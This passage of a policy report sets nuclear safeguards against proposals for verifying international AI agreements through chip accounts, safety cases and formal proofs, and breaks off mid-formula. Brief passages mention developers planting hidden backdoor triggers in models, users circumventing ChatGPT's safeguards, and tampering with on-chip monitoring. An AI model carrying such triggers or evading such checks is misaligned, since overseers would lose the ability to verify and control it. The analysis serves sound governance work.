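# Nuclear Safeguards as a Template for International AI Verification

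## How nuclear safeguards work

Nuclear safeguards are the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. The agency has existed since 1957 as an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system, according to *Treaty Verification* (2025), a primer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Whether inspectors could police an agreement that allows only certified AI models as the IAEA polices plutonium and uranium depends on what nuclear inspectors do, and much of their work is bookkeeping.

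An AI model's weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Compute is the processing done by AI chips, measured in arithmetic operations or chip-hours. In a safety case, a developer sets out reasons and evidence for believing that the risks of a system are acceptable when people use it for a given purpose in a given setting. A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, which a program can check, that a system meets a precisely written specification. A certificate would record that a named model or system had passed on the basis of a safety case or a formal proof.

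### The duty and the agreement

Article III of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards set out in an agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's model text for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), sets out the procedures. Diplomats know it by its document number, INFCIRC/153. An agreement based on this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

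Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state accepts safeguards on all source and special fissionable material in every peaceful nuclear activity on its territory or under its control anywhere. In practice, this means uranium, thorium and plutonium past the ore stage. The IAEA has both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards are applied to all of this material. In the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA interprets that scope as including undeclared material, so a state cannot reduce the agency's task by leaving material out of its declaration.

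Safeguards do not cover all of a state's nuclear material. The procedures do not apply in mines and ore mills, and begin in full only once the material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. They end when the IAEA determines that the material is used up, too dilute to matter or practically irrecoverable. A state may ask the agency to exempt small amounts, up to roughly a kilogram of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in total. It may also withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine reactors. It must then tell the agency how much material is outside safeguards, but the agency has no access to the military activity itself.

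The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) have no such duty. Under a voluntary offer, each gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the agency picks some to inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular items, often because a foreign supplier insisted. The rules for these item-specific agreements are older than INFCIRC/153. Under the text that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, safeguards should carry over to any special fissionable material that a safeguarded item produces, such as plutonium bred in a safeguarded reactor. As a result of these arrangements, the states that already have nuclear weapons accept the fewest checks.

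### How much and how soon

INFCIRC/153 gives safeguards one technical objective, the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and relies on the risk of early detection to deter diversion. The IAEA has defined both "timely" and "significant" numerically.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. It includes material that would be lost in processing, so it is not the same as a critical mass. Timeliness is based on conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

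| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound; 1–3 months in spent fuel | One month; three months in spent fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | As for plutonium | As for plutonium |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium | As for plutonium |
| Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | Twelve months |
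| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | Twelve months |

The conversion times rest on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built its workshops, rehearsed the process with substitute materials and tested every non-nuclear component, and lacks only the metal. They exclude the time needed for transport and final assembly.

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces the IAEA's planning rule that detection time should roughly equal conversion time, though it may be longer in a state where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. The one-month detection goal is too long to meet that rule for metal or pure compounds. A state that diverted 25 kg of uranium-235 in metal form the day after an inspection could, on the agency's own estimates, have bomb parts almost three weeks before the month was up. The agency still holds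 states to the goal. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) describes a letter of 30 July 2025 in which it reminded Tehran of the one-month figure for highly enriched uranium while it was seeking access to facilities that military attacks had damaged.

### What the state declares

Each state must keep the primary accounts of its nuclear material through its own system of accounting and control. The IAEA tests that system's findings with its own measurements.

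The state first gives the IAEA design information for each plant, which for a new facility must happen before nuclear material enters. In current practice, the state reports a new plant as soon as it decides to build one and fills in a standard questionnaire. The information covers the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the route that material takes through it, and the operator's measurement methods. Inspectors visit to confirm that the building matches the description. The IAEA also lists the essential equipment that affects what the plant can do and how much it can hold. If the operator plans a change that matters for safeguards, the state must send new information early enough for the IAEA to adjust.

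The agency uses the design to mark out material balance areas. These are spaces, such as a whole plant or one section of it, where everything that crosses the boundary can be measured and everything inside can be counted or measured. The agency also selects "strategic points", where measurements, seals and cameras will together give it the information it needs. To protect operators, the state can ask the agency to study sensitive drawings on the state's own premises, so that no copy goes to Vienna. It can also ask for a special balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, and inspectors then account for what enters and leaves that area.

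The accounts begin with an initial report on all the nuclear material in the state, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA builds a single inventory from this report. The state then has 30 days from the end of each month to report every change in that month: imports and exports, shipments between plants, plutonium produced and uranium burned in reactors, measured waste, and accidental loss. Each entry identifies a batch and gives its weight, in grams for plutonium and enriched uranium and in kilograms for natural uranium and thorium. The state must send a special report without delay if it suspects a loss above an agreed limit, or if a container or barrier changes unexpectedly in a way that would let someone remove material. Operators must keep the underlying records for at least five years.

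### The material balance

At intervals, normally once a year at a large plant, the operator halts work, clears out the equipment as far as possible and measures everything on hand. The state sends the result within 30 days, with a list of every batch. The IAEA can now compare the stock in the books with the stock on the floor. The difference is material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

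If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 590 kg at the final stocktaking, it has accounted for 8,490 kg of the 8,500 kg it held or received. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is the remaining 10 kg.

A discrepancy of ten kilograms is more than a significant quantity, but it may have an innocent explanation, depending on the form of the material. In a reactor or a fuel store, the material is in identifiable assemblies that inspectors can count. The operator has to weigh and sample liquids, gases and powders, and every reading carries an error. Some material also stays behind in filters and pipework or sticks to the walls of the equipment, which the IAEA calls hold-up. Operators mostly estimate hold-up from models, which are less accurate than ordinary accountancy measurements, and they may recover some of it only when they dismantle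 the plant.

How large a loss could such errors hide? Suppose that a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and that the overall measurement error, expressed as one standard deviation, is 1% of that, or 80 kg. If nothing is missing, the MUF will still scatter around zero with that spread. Inspectors must therefore choose a threshold above which they treat the gap as an alarm. To keep false alarms to 5%, they have to set it 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. Now suppose that someone has removed an amount L. The MUF scatters around L instead, and for it to pass the threshold 95% of the time, L must lie another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

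L = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. A thief who took only one would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than an honest operator would.

Both inputs are realistic. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and the IAEA has long used 1% as its planning figure for the error in plutonium accounts at such plants.

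The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, however, because it treats the 1% as an error that runs in the same direction all year, as it would with a badly calibrated instrument. Random errors partly cancel, so a random 1% error in each of 100 equal batches shrinks to 0.1% of the total. Shorter accounting periods also help. If the plant balanced its accounts every month, each period would cover about 667 kg, and the same test would detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg, just under three significant quantities (ignoring errors in measuring the stock itself). Monthly accounting would be much less effective against what the IAEA calls protracted diversion, the removal of a little at a time, because a steady bias in the instruments and a steady theft look the same in the accounts.

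The agency's list of concealment methods includes this tactic under the name "diversion into MUF". The state removes material and attributes the gap to measurement error. A cruder method is to falsify the records, for instance by overstating shipments or understating production, which inspectors counter with independent measurements. The IAEA's formal technical conclusion under INFCIRC/153 is correspondingly modest. It gives the MUF for each material balance area over a given period and the limits of accuracy on that figure.

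### Seals, cameras and random samples

Material accountancy alone cannot protect a large bulk-handling plant, so INFCIRC/153 pairs it with containment and surveillance. Containment means the walls, vessels and containers that hold the material, with seals on their openings. If inspectors measure the contents of a drum and seal it, and the seal is intact a year later, the original measurement still holds and they need not repeat it. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Surveillance consists largely of cameras, which record whether anyone opened a hatch or moved a cask between inspections.

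Cameras and seals do not make the material balance more precise, but they help because a thief who could hide the theft of 8 kg within the measurement error would still have to get the material past them. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), citing an IAEA video, reports that in 2025 the agency had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in service and verified more than 24,000 seals.

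Random sampling deals with a different limit, the inspectors' time. Imagine a store of 400 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. To get one significant quantity, a thief must empty four cans and fill them with something else. If inspectors choose cans at random, the number they need to measure is roughly

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of cans, d the number of dummies among them and β the chance of missing every dummy that the inspectors are willing to accept. For a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy, n comes to 211 cans. For a 50% chance it is 64. The IAEA does work at the lower level in some cases; its glossary gives a 50% chance of detecting gross defects as an example for a check on fresh fuel. The operator cannot know in advance which cans the inspectors will choose, and that uncertainty is where the deterrence comes from.

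### Four kinds of visit

Comprehensive safeguards agreements provide for ad hoc, routine and special inspections. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, adds complementary access. The IAEA's board approved its model text in May 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme had, by the agency's account, shown the limits of checking only what states declare.

| Visit | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
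|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc inspection | To verify the initial report and changes since; to check material that crosses a border | Wherever the initial report or the first inspections indicate nuclear material; the place of packing or unpacking | At least one week; 24 hours for cross-border transfers |
| Routine inspection | To compare reports with records, verify quantities and look into the causes of MUF | Agreed strategic points, and the records | At least 24 hours at plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%; one week elsewhere; a portion without notice |
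| Special inspection | To follow up a special report, or to act when the state's information is inadequate | Further places or information, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consultation |
| Complementary access | To look for undeclared material, settle an inconsistency or confirm that a plant has closed | Any place on a nuclear site, and certain other locations | At least 24 hours; two hours for a place on a site that inspectors are already visiting |

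A single visit can combine several of these, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells plant operators in its rule on *IAEA inspections*.

Most of the work is routine inspection, and INFCIRC/153 limits how much of it each type of plant can receive. A reactor gets at most one sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 inspector-days, where an inspector-day is a day on which one inspector has access. For a larger plant that handles plutonium, the ceiling is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the inventory or the annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater, and the ceiling never falls below 450 inspector-days. The ceiling for the 8,000 kg plant would be about 2,680 inspector-days, enough for seven inspectors on site every day of the year. The older item-specific rules allow more inspection. Under them, according to *International Safeguards*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts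 Institute of Technology, the agency may inspect any power reactor continuously.

States have other means of control. A state can object to an individual inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else, although repeated refusals go to the IAEA's board. It can send escorts with inspectors, as long as they do not delay the work. Inspectors may not operate plant equipment themselves and must ask the operator to do it.

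A special inspection can take inspectors beyond the strategic points, even to places the state has not declared, but only if the state agrees to the extra access. If the state refuses, the question goes to the board or to arbitration. If the board decides that action is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to comply without delay, before the dispute is settled, but it cannot force the state to do so.

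Complementary access avoids much of this confrontation because a state with an Additional Protocol has already agreed to the visits. Inspectors look around, use radiation detectors and take environmental samples, in which a laboratory may find traces of undeclared work. The protocol also requires the state to declare its uranium mines and concentration plants, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and exports of listed equipment and materials.

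States don't have to sign the Additional Protocol, and the access it gives inspectors is limited. The IAEA may not use complementary access mechanically or systematically to verify everything in the wider declarations. It can visit a factory or laboratory away from nuclear material only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and it must normally give the state a chance to clear the matter up first. The state can also insist on managed access, covering or removing commercially secret or weapons-relevant details as long as the inspectors can still make the checks they came to make.

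### From evidence to a yearly conclusion

For a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, IAEA analysts look for missing declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. They first work out the technically plausible routes to one significant quantity. In one example from the agency's glossary, a state secretly reprocesses declared spent fuel at a declared plant, then converts the product to metal at an undeclared site. The analysts set a detection target for steps along each route and plan the year's inspections around those targets. They consider the state's fuel cycle, the quality of its accounting system and its record of cooperation, but do not judge whether it intends to build a bomb.

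Each year the agency draws a conclusion about each state and reports it to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The most favourable is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. Only a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol can receive it. For a state without the protocol, the conclusion covers only declared material. The conclusion is narrower still for the five nuclear-weapon states. Nuclear Engineering International reports that it covers only material in the facilities the agency selected, and states that this material remained in peaceful activities or that the state withdrew it as the agreement allows.

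For 2025 the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both instruments in force. These figures come from the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), a statement to the board's June meeting. The agency could draw no conclusion for states that keep an outdated version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures where a state has little or no nuclear material. It also could not draw a conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. Even where it has full access, the agency's stated aim is to provide "credible assurances" rather than certainty.

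When the Director General suspects non-compliance, the matter goes to the board, according to an older IAEA booklet. Under INFCIRC/153, the board can act once it finds that the agency is unable to verify that there was no diversion, even if it has not found that the state diverted anything. It must first weigh how much assurance the inspections provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The board can then report the case to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA's Statute also lets it cut off the agency's assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and suspend a state's membership rights. Stronger measures, such as binding sanctions, are up to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto.

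### Scale and cost

The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. According to Xinhua, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, took nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Visits are mostly short. Inspectors spent a little over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or under five days per activity if there were about 3,000 activities that year.

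The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, 39% of an operational budget of €436.1 million. That is about €57,000 for each of the 3,000 field verifications, including the cost of laboratories, cameras and analysts in Vienna. Member states also make voluntary contributions, which these figures exclude.

Funding for safeguards has not kept up with the workload. The amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards continue to grow, but member states held the 2026 budget at the previous year's cash level and refused a 3.8% adjustment for prices. In May 2026, the G-77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, told the board that the draft update for 2027 did the same (G-77 and China, 2026). A month later, the Director General warned that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August.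 More than half of the member states had not paid their contributions, according to the EU's statement *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* traces the shortage to the richest members, because the United States and China are together responsible for 45% of the annual budget and have increasingly paid late.

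## The case for counting chips as safeguards count uranium

Most detailed proposals for an "IAEA for AI" apply the nuclear template to hardware, because a company can copy a model's weights in minutes but not the chips that trained it. An inspectorate would keep accounts of specialised AI chips, much as the IAEA keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium, and would then know where anyone could train a powerful model.

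### From OpenAI's proposal to the Security Council

In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The agency would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test systems against safety standards and restrict their deployment. Most of these powers concern models, but the three leaders thought the plan was workable because the agency could track hardware through its compute and energy use.

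By June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had also proposed such an agency, according to Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, which opposes the idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later held up the IAEA as an example in an interview. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites his remark and also objects to it.

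*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an agency and a separate agreement. The International AI Agency would monitor and harmonise national rules, which would apply to AI projects according to how much compute they use. The Secure Chips Agreement would be a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips, the counterpart of the NPT, and would build on existing export controls. The nuclear system has the same division, because the IAEA carries out inspections but the duty to accept them comes from the NPT.

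In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general called for the world to regulate AI as it does nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A day later, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The organisation Üzümcü ran inspects chemical plants much as the IAEA inspects nuclear ones.

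At a Security Council meeting on the risks of frontier AI on 23 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess the most capable models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that two months later Guterres urged states to agree on a framework for AI risks within a year and to put it under independent oversight. The next day he told the Council that people trust nuclear energy, like aviation and medicine, because governments held its makers to account, and he asked for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These appeals are for verification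 in general, but the researchers who have worked out what an inspector would count have mostly settled on chips.

### Why chips look like uranium

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) stresses how much AI and nuclear weapons differ, but it accepts the premise behind counting chips, which is that both technologies depend on an input few actors can obtain at the necessary scale. A bomb needs enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and a large AI model needs advanced chips.

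The supply of chips is in some respects even narrower. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe the chokepoints in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how inspectors could enforce AI agreements. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that frontier AI chips need. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory.

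Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the comparison between compute and nuclear material is better than its critics allow. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he argues that chip supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, since there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers, and perhaps soon ten. The nine are states that have nuclear weapons, whereas TSMC and ASML are suppliers, so it would be fairer to count the states that can enrich uranium, of which there are around a dozen. That comparison also favours Brundage. Iran built an enrichment plant underground and kept it secret for years, while Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a hidden factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be too large and complex.

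The main qualification is China, whose largest chipmaker, SMIC, already makes AI processors for Huawei without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. These processors lag behind TSMC's best chips, but an inspectorate that watched only TSMC would miss them, so keeping the accounts requires China's cooperation as well as Taiwan's.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. They draw a lot of power, and their cooling equipment distinguishes them from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

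### How a chip account would work

The fullest early design came from Mauricio Baker at Stanford. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed verification under nuclear non-proliferation treaties, American–Soviet arms limits and test bans, and asked whether AI inspectors would face harder problems than nuclear inspectors had managed. Baker did not assume a particular treaty, but one sample rule would require a developer to stop training a large model once its measured ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a given level. Inspectors would enforce such rules with the help of mechanisms built into the chips, so they would need to know where the chips were and whether the mechanisms were intact.

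A cheating state could divert new chips to undeclared places, run chips at undeclared sites, or tamper with chips at sites the inspectors know about. Baker's scheme for verified chip accounts includes checks against each, adapted from methods that states have already accepted in nuclear agreements.

Accounting for chips begins with declarations, in which states may have to disclose where their data centres are. This could be sensitive, but Baker points out that nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

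New chips then enter the books at the factory, each with an identity that inspectors can check again later. From there the arithmetic is that of the material balance:

chips that should be present = opening stock + deliveries − transfers out − verified scrap

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, takes delivery of 20,000, ships 5,000 to another declared site and scraps 1,000 in front of an inspector. It should now hold 114,000. If inspectors find 113,500, then 500 chips are missing. Chips come in whole numbers, so the operator cannot attribute the gap to measurement error, as the operator of a reprocessing plant can. Clerks make mistakes and technicians throw away broken chips, but the operator can trace and correct these errors.

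Inspectors don't have to check every chip at a declared site. If a cheat has replaced 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips with fakes, the sampling formula used for cans of plutonium gives about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding a fake. That is a far smaller share of the stock than in the plutonium store, because the cheat needs so many chips and each one swapped is another chance of being caught. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If all of them were registered and someone had swapped 10,000 for fakes, about 6,000 random checks across the whole stock would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

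That figure comes with two conditions. Inspectors need a reliable way to tell a genuine chip from a fake, and checks for tampering matter most here because a real chip with a disabled monitoring mechanism would pass a simple count. They also need a way to look for undeclared sites, because sampling cannot detect chips that were never recorded. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses tips from national intelligence agencies and its own limited information to identify suspect sites, then investigates them.

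Baker envisions at least three layers of defence, so that no single check has to be perfect. If three independent layers each caught half of all attempts, a cheat would get past all of them one time in eight. That figure is optimistic, because real layers overlap and share weaknesses.

### What the counting would cost

Baker roughly calculates that direct inspection costs, including interruptions to data centres, would be lower than or about the same as those states accept for nuclear non-proliferation. This estimate assumes that the rules cover only compute-intensive AI development in data centres and that developers can't use ordinary consumer chips to evade them. It excludes the cost of building verification into the chips and of any computing power this uses up. Baker is more tentative about these additional costs, and says only that research and a narrow scope could in theory keep the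 total comparable.

The inspection estimate looks reasonable against the IAEA's figures. If all 20.2 million chips were at sites of 10,000, there would be about 2,020 sites. A nuclear field verification costs about €57,000, so one visit a year to each site would cost about €115 million at that rate. That is about two thirds of the IAEA's verification budget for 2026, and less than €6 per chip.

Besides price, Baker saw another obstacle in 2023. States were less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority. That has changed to some extent. In September 2026, 128 of 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But a state can mention AI without accepting verification,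 and the United States, which has the most at stake, was unmoved. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Baker suggests dealing with political resistance by starting small, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's inspections spread from research reactors to every nuclear facility in a state, and the two superpowers accepted inspectors for medium-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. A modest system for chips would create precedents and working methods that governments could extend quickly if they became alarmed. Baker also acknowledges that nuclear inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared facilities before the Iraqi case pushed governments to tighten the system.

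### What later work changed

Baker's design was a way to enforce whatever rules states might choose. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published a draft agreement that sets particular rules. Under a coalition led by the United States and China, it would limit the scale of training runs and restrict some research to halt the advance towards superintelligence, while leaving today's safe applications in use. It would check the limits by tracking chips and verifying their use.

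The MIRI draft is much stricter than Baker's proposal about where chips may be. It would have states gather them into monitored facilities, whereas Baker's inspectors would check them at the sites states declare. MIRI's is the only one of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare that requires this. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator must also switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Nuclear inspectors in the same position have to leave the matter to the IAEA's board.

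How to Catch a GPU, published in July 2026, examines where such a system would fail first. Koopmanschap and Barten begin with a threshold, the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Any collection of chips above the threshold has to be under control, so inspectors have three jobs.

| Job | Main tools | If a smaller cluster is enough for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored chips within the rules | Resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, repeat runs of declared work; a complete shutdown as the last resort | Still works, but costs more |
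| Bring every new chip under control | Tracking from factory to data centre, limits on transfers and on chipmaking equipment; a halt to production as the last resort | Tracking still works; secret factories gradually become feasible |
| Find chips that nobody declared | Satellites, power use, sales records, informants | Fails first |

Researchers have put the most effort into the first job in the table, controlling monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in the eight proposals into 15 types for that job, 11 for new chips and eight for hidden chips. Two of the proposals include no measures for finding hidden chips.

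That gap matters because the world has already made and sold millions of chips without any such accounts. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may still be unknown. The facilities that Epoch AI has identified, in an effort aimed only at large sites, hold about 15% of the total. If a tenth of the 3.36 million belonged to someone who wanted to hide them, they would fill more than 30 sites of 10,000 chips each, which is about the smallest size that satellites reliably find. If developers need less compute for the same capability in the future, inspectors will have to look for even smaller sites.

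Supporters of chip accounts reasonably reply that the search for hidden chips need not go on indefinitely. Once inspectors track every new chip from the factory, nobody can add to a hidden stock, so the search matters mainly when the agreement begins. Chips also wear out, whereas plutonium keeps for thousands of years, so a state that hid a cluster at the start could not replace its chips as they aged. It is therefore urgent to start tracking production, even before states agree on anything else, because every year of untracked sales enlarges the stock that inspectors would have to find.

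Koopmanschap and Barten call the measures for the other two jobs technically sufficient largely because someone could, if all else failed, cut the power or stop the factories. Their analysis leaves out the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that would make a government hesitate to do either. It also covers only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

The stricter regime would also cost more than Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections suggests. The IAEA's verification budget works out to about €12,000 for each of the 14,000 or so days its inspectors spend in the field each year. At that rate, keeping one inspector on duty every day at each of 2,020 sites would cost around €9 billion a year, more than 50 times the IAEA's verification budget. The true figure would be lower, since much of that budget pays for laboratories and analysts, and since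 gathering chips into fewer sites would reduce the number of inspectors needed. Even €9 billion is only about €450 a year for each chip, against a purchase price in the tens of thousands of dollars. The industry could afford that, but states could not fund it as readily as they fund the IAEA.

### What an inspector would still not know

Material accountancy works for plutonium partly because a state has to move the material to misuse it, whereas chips can be misused where they are. The same rack can run a translation service in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon, and the chip count will be correct both times. Baker and MIRI both therefore add checks on what the chips compute, which are technically much harder than counting them.

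Even a reliable record of the computing would not show whether the resulting model was safe. Brundage, who wants an IAEA for AI, expects it to keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models without much trouble, but thinks the top hundred would be far harder. Brundage also doubts that inspectors could easily tell whether a company had switched off a critical safety feature because it was slowing the work down. Counting chips would not reveal this, since none would be missing. Someone would have to examine the model itself and the evidence for its safety, and OpenAI's original proposal provided for this by giving its agency the power to audit and test. Inspectors would still need the chip accounts to know which data centres to visit. Without them, a developer could avoid examination by training the model at a site unknown to the agency.

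## The case for certifying each model by safety case or proof

Because chip accounts cannot show whether a model is safe, some researchers want an agreement to require evidence about the model itself. Nobody could release a powerful model, or perhaps even train one, without first showing that it was safe enough. The evidence could be a safety case, a formal proof, or a safety case that uses a proof as part of its evidence.

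### What a safety case contains

Industries such as energy and transport once treated a design as safe if it followed the rulebook. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that practice, and safety cases spread as an alternative. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain how safety cases would work for the most capable AI models. The developer writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a regulator or company board uses it to decide whether to go ahead. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Even after running the best available tests, the developer must explain why the results mean the risk is acceptable.

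Buhl and colleagues illustrate the four parts with an imaginary model. They do not suggest that their sketch would be good enough for a real model.

| Part | What the developer must state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which system the case covers, in what use and on what assumptions | A model with 1 trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account, while an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff |
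| Objective | How safe is safe enough | A chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
| Argument | Why the system meets the objective | The model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because its abilities stay below certain limits |
| Evidence | What supports each claim | Test results, reports from outside testers, expert advice on where to set the limits, forecasts of how far users could improve the model |

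No test could confirm that objective directly. Running a system for T years without a disaster rules out, with 95% confidence, only disaster rates above about 3/T per year. To rule out a rate of one in ten million per year, the system would have to run for 30 million years without one. The figure can therefore only come from the argument, and in the example it depends on the claim that a model below the limits cannot kill a thousand people.

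The argument that a model is incapable of serious harm stops working as models improve. Once a model is capable of such harm, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards will contain it or that it will not use its abilities to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance for such systems.

### Specification, world model and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone can never justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. Users found ways around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A developer could even plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard for testers to find. This possibility matters more in an agreement between rival states than in ordinary regulation, because the developer may be working for a state that wants to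 cheat.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes an approach with three components. The specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification, provided that the world behaves as the world model describes. If a complete proof cannot be produced, the verifier may instead put an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

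One example is an AI system that translates software from the programming language C into Rust, a newer language. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model covers the inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can do. The proof is about the translated program, so nobody has to understand the AI system that wrote it.

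Engineers already write specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a robot from colliding with things. It is much harder to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0, where there is none, to 7, which would cover everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3.

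The world model may also be wrong, and the resulting doubt accumulates. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the chance that the real system stays within the specification is at least

(1 − ε)^n

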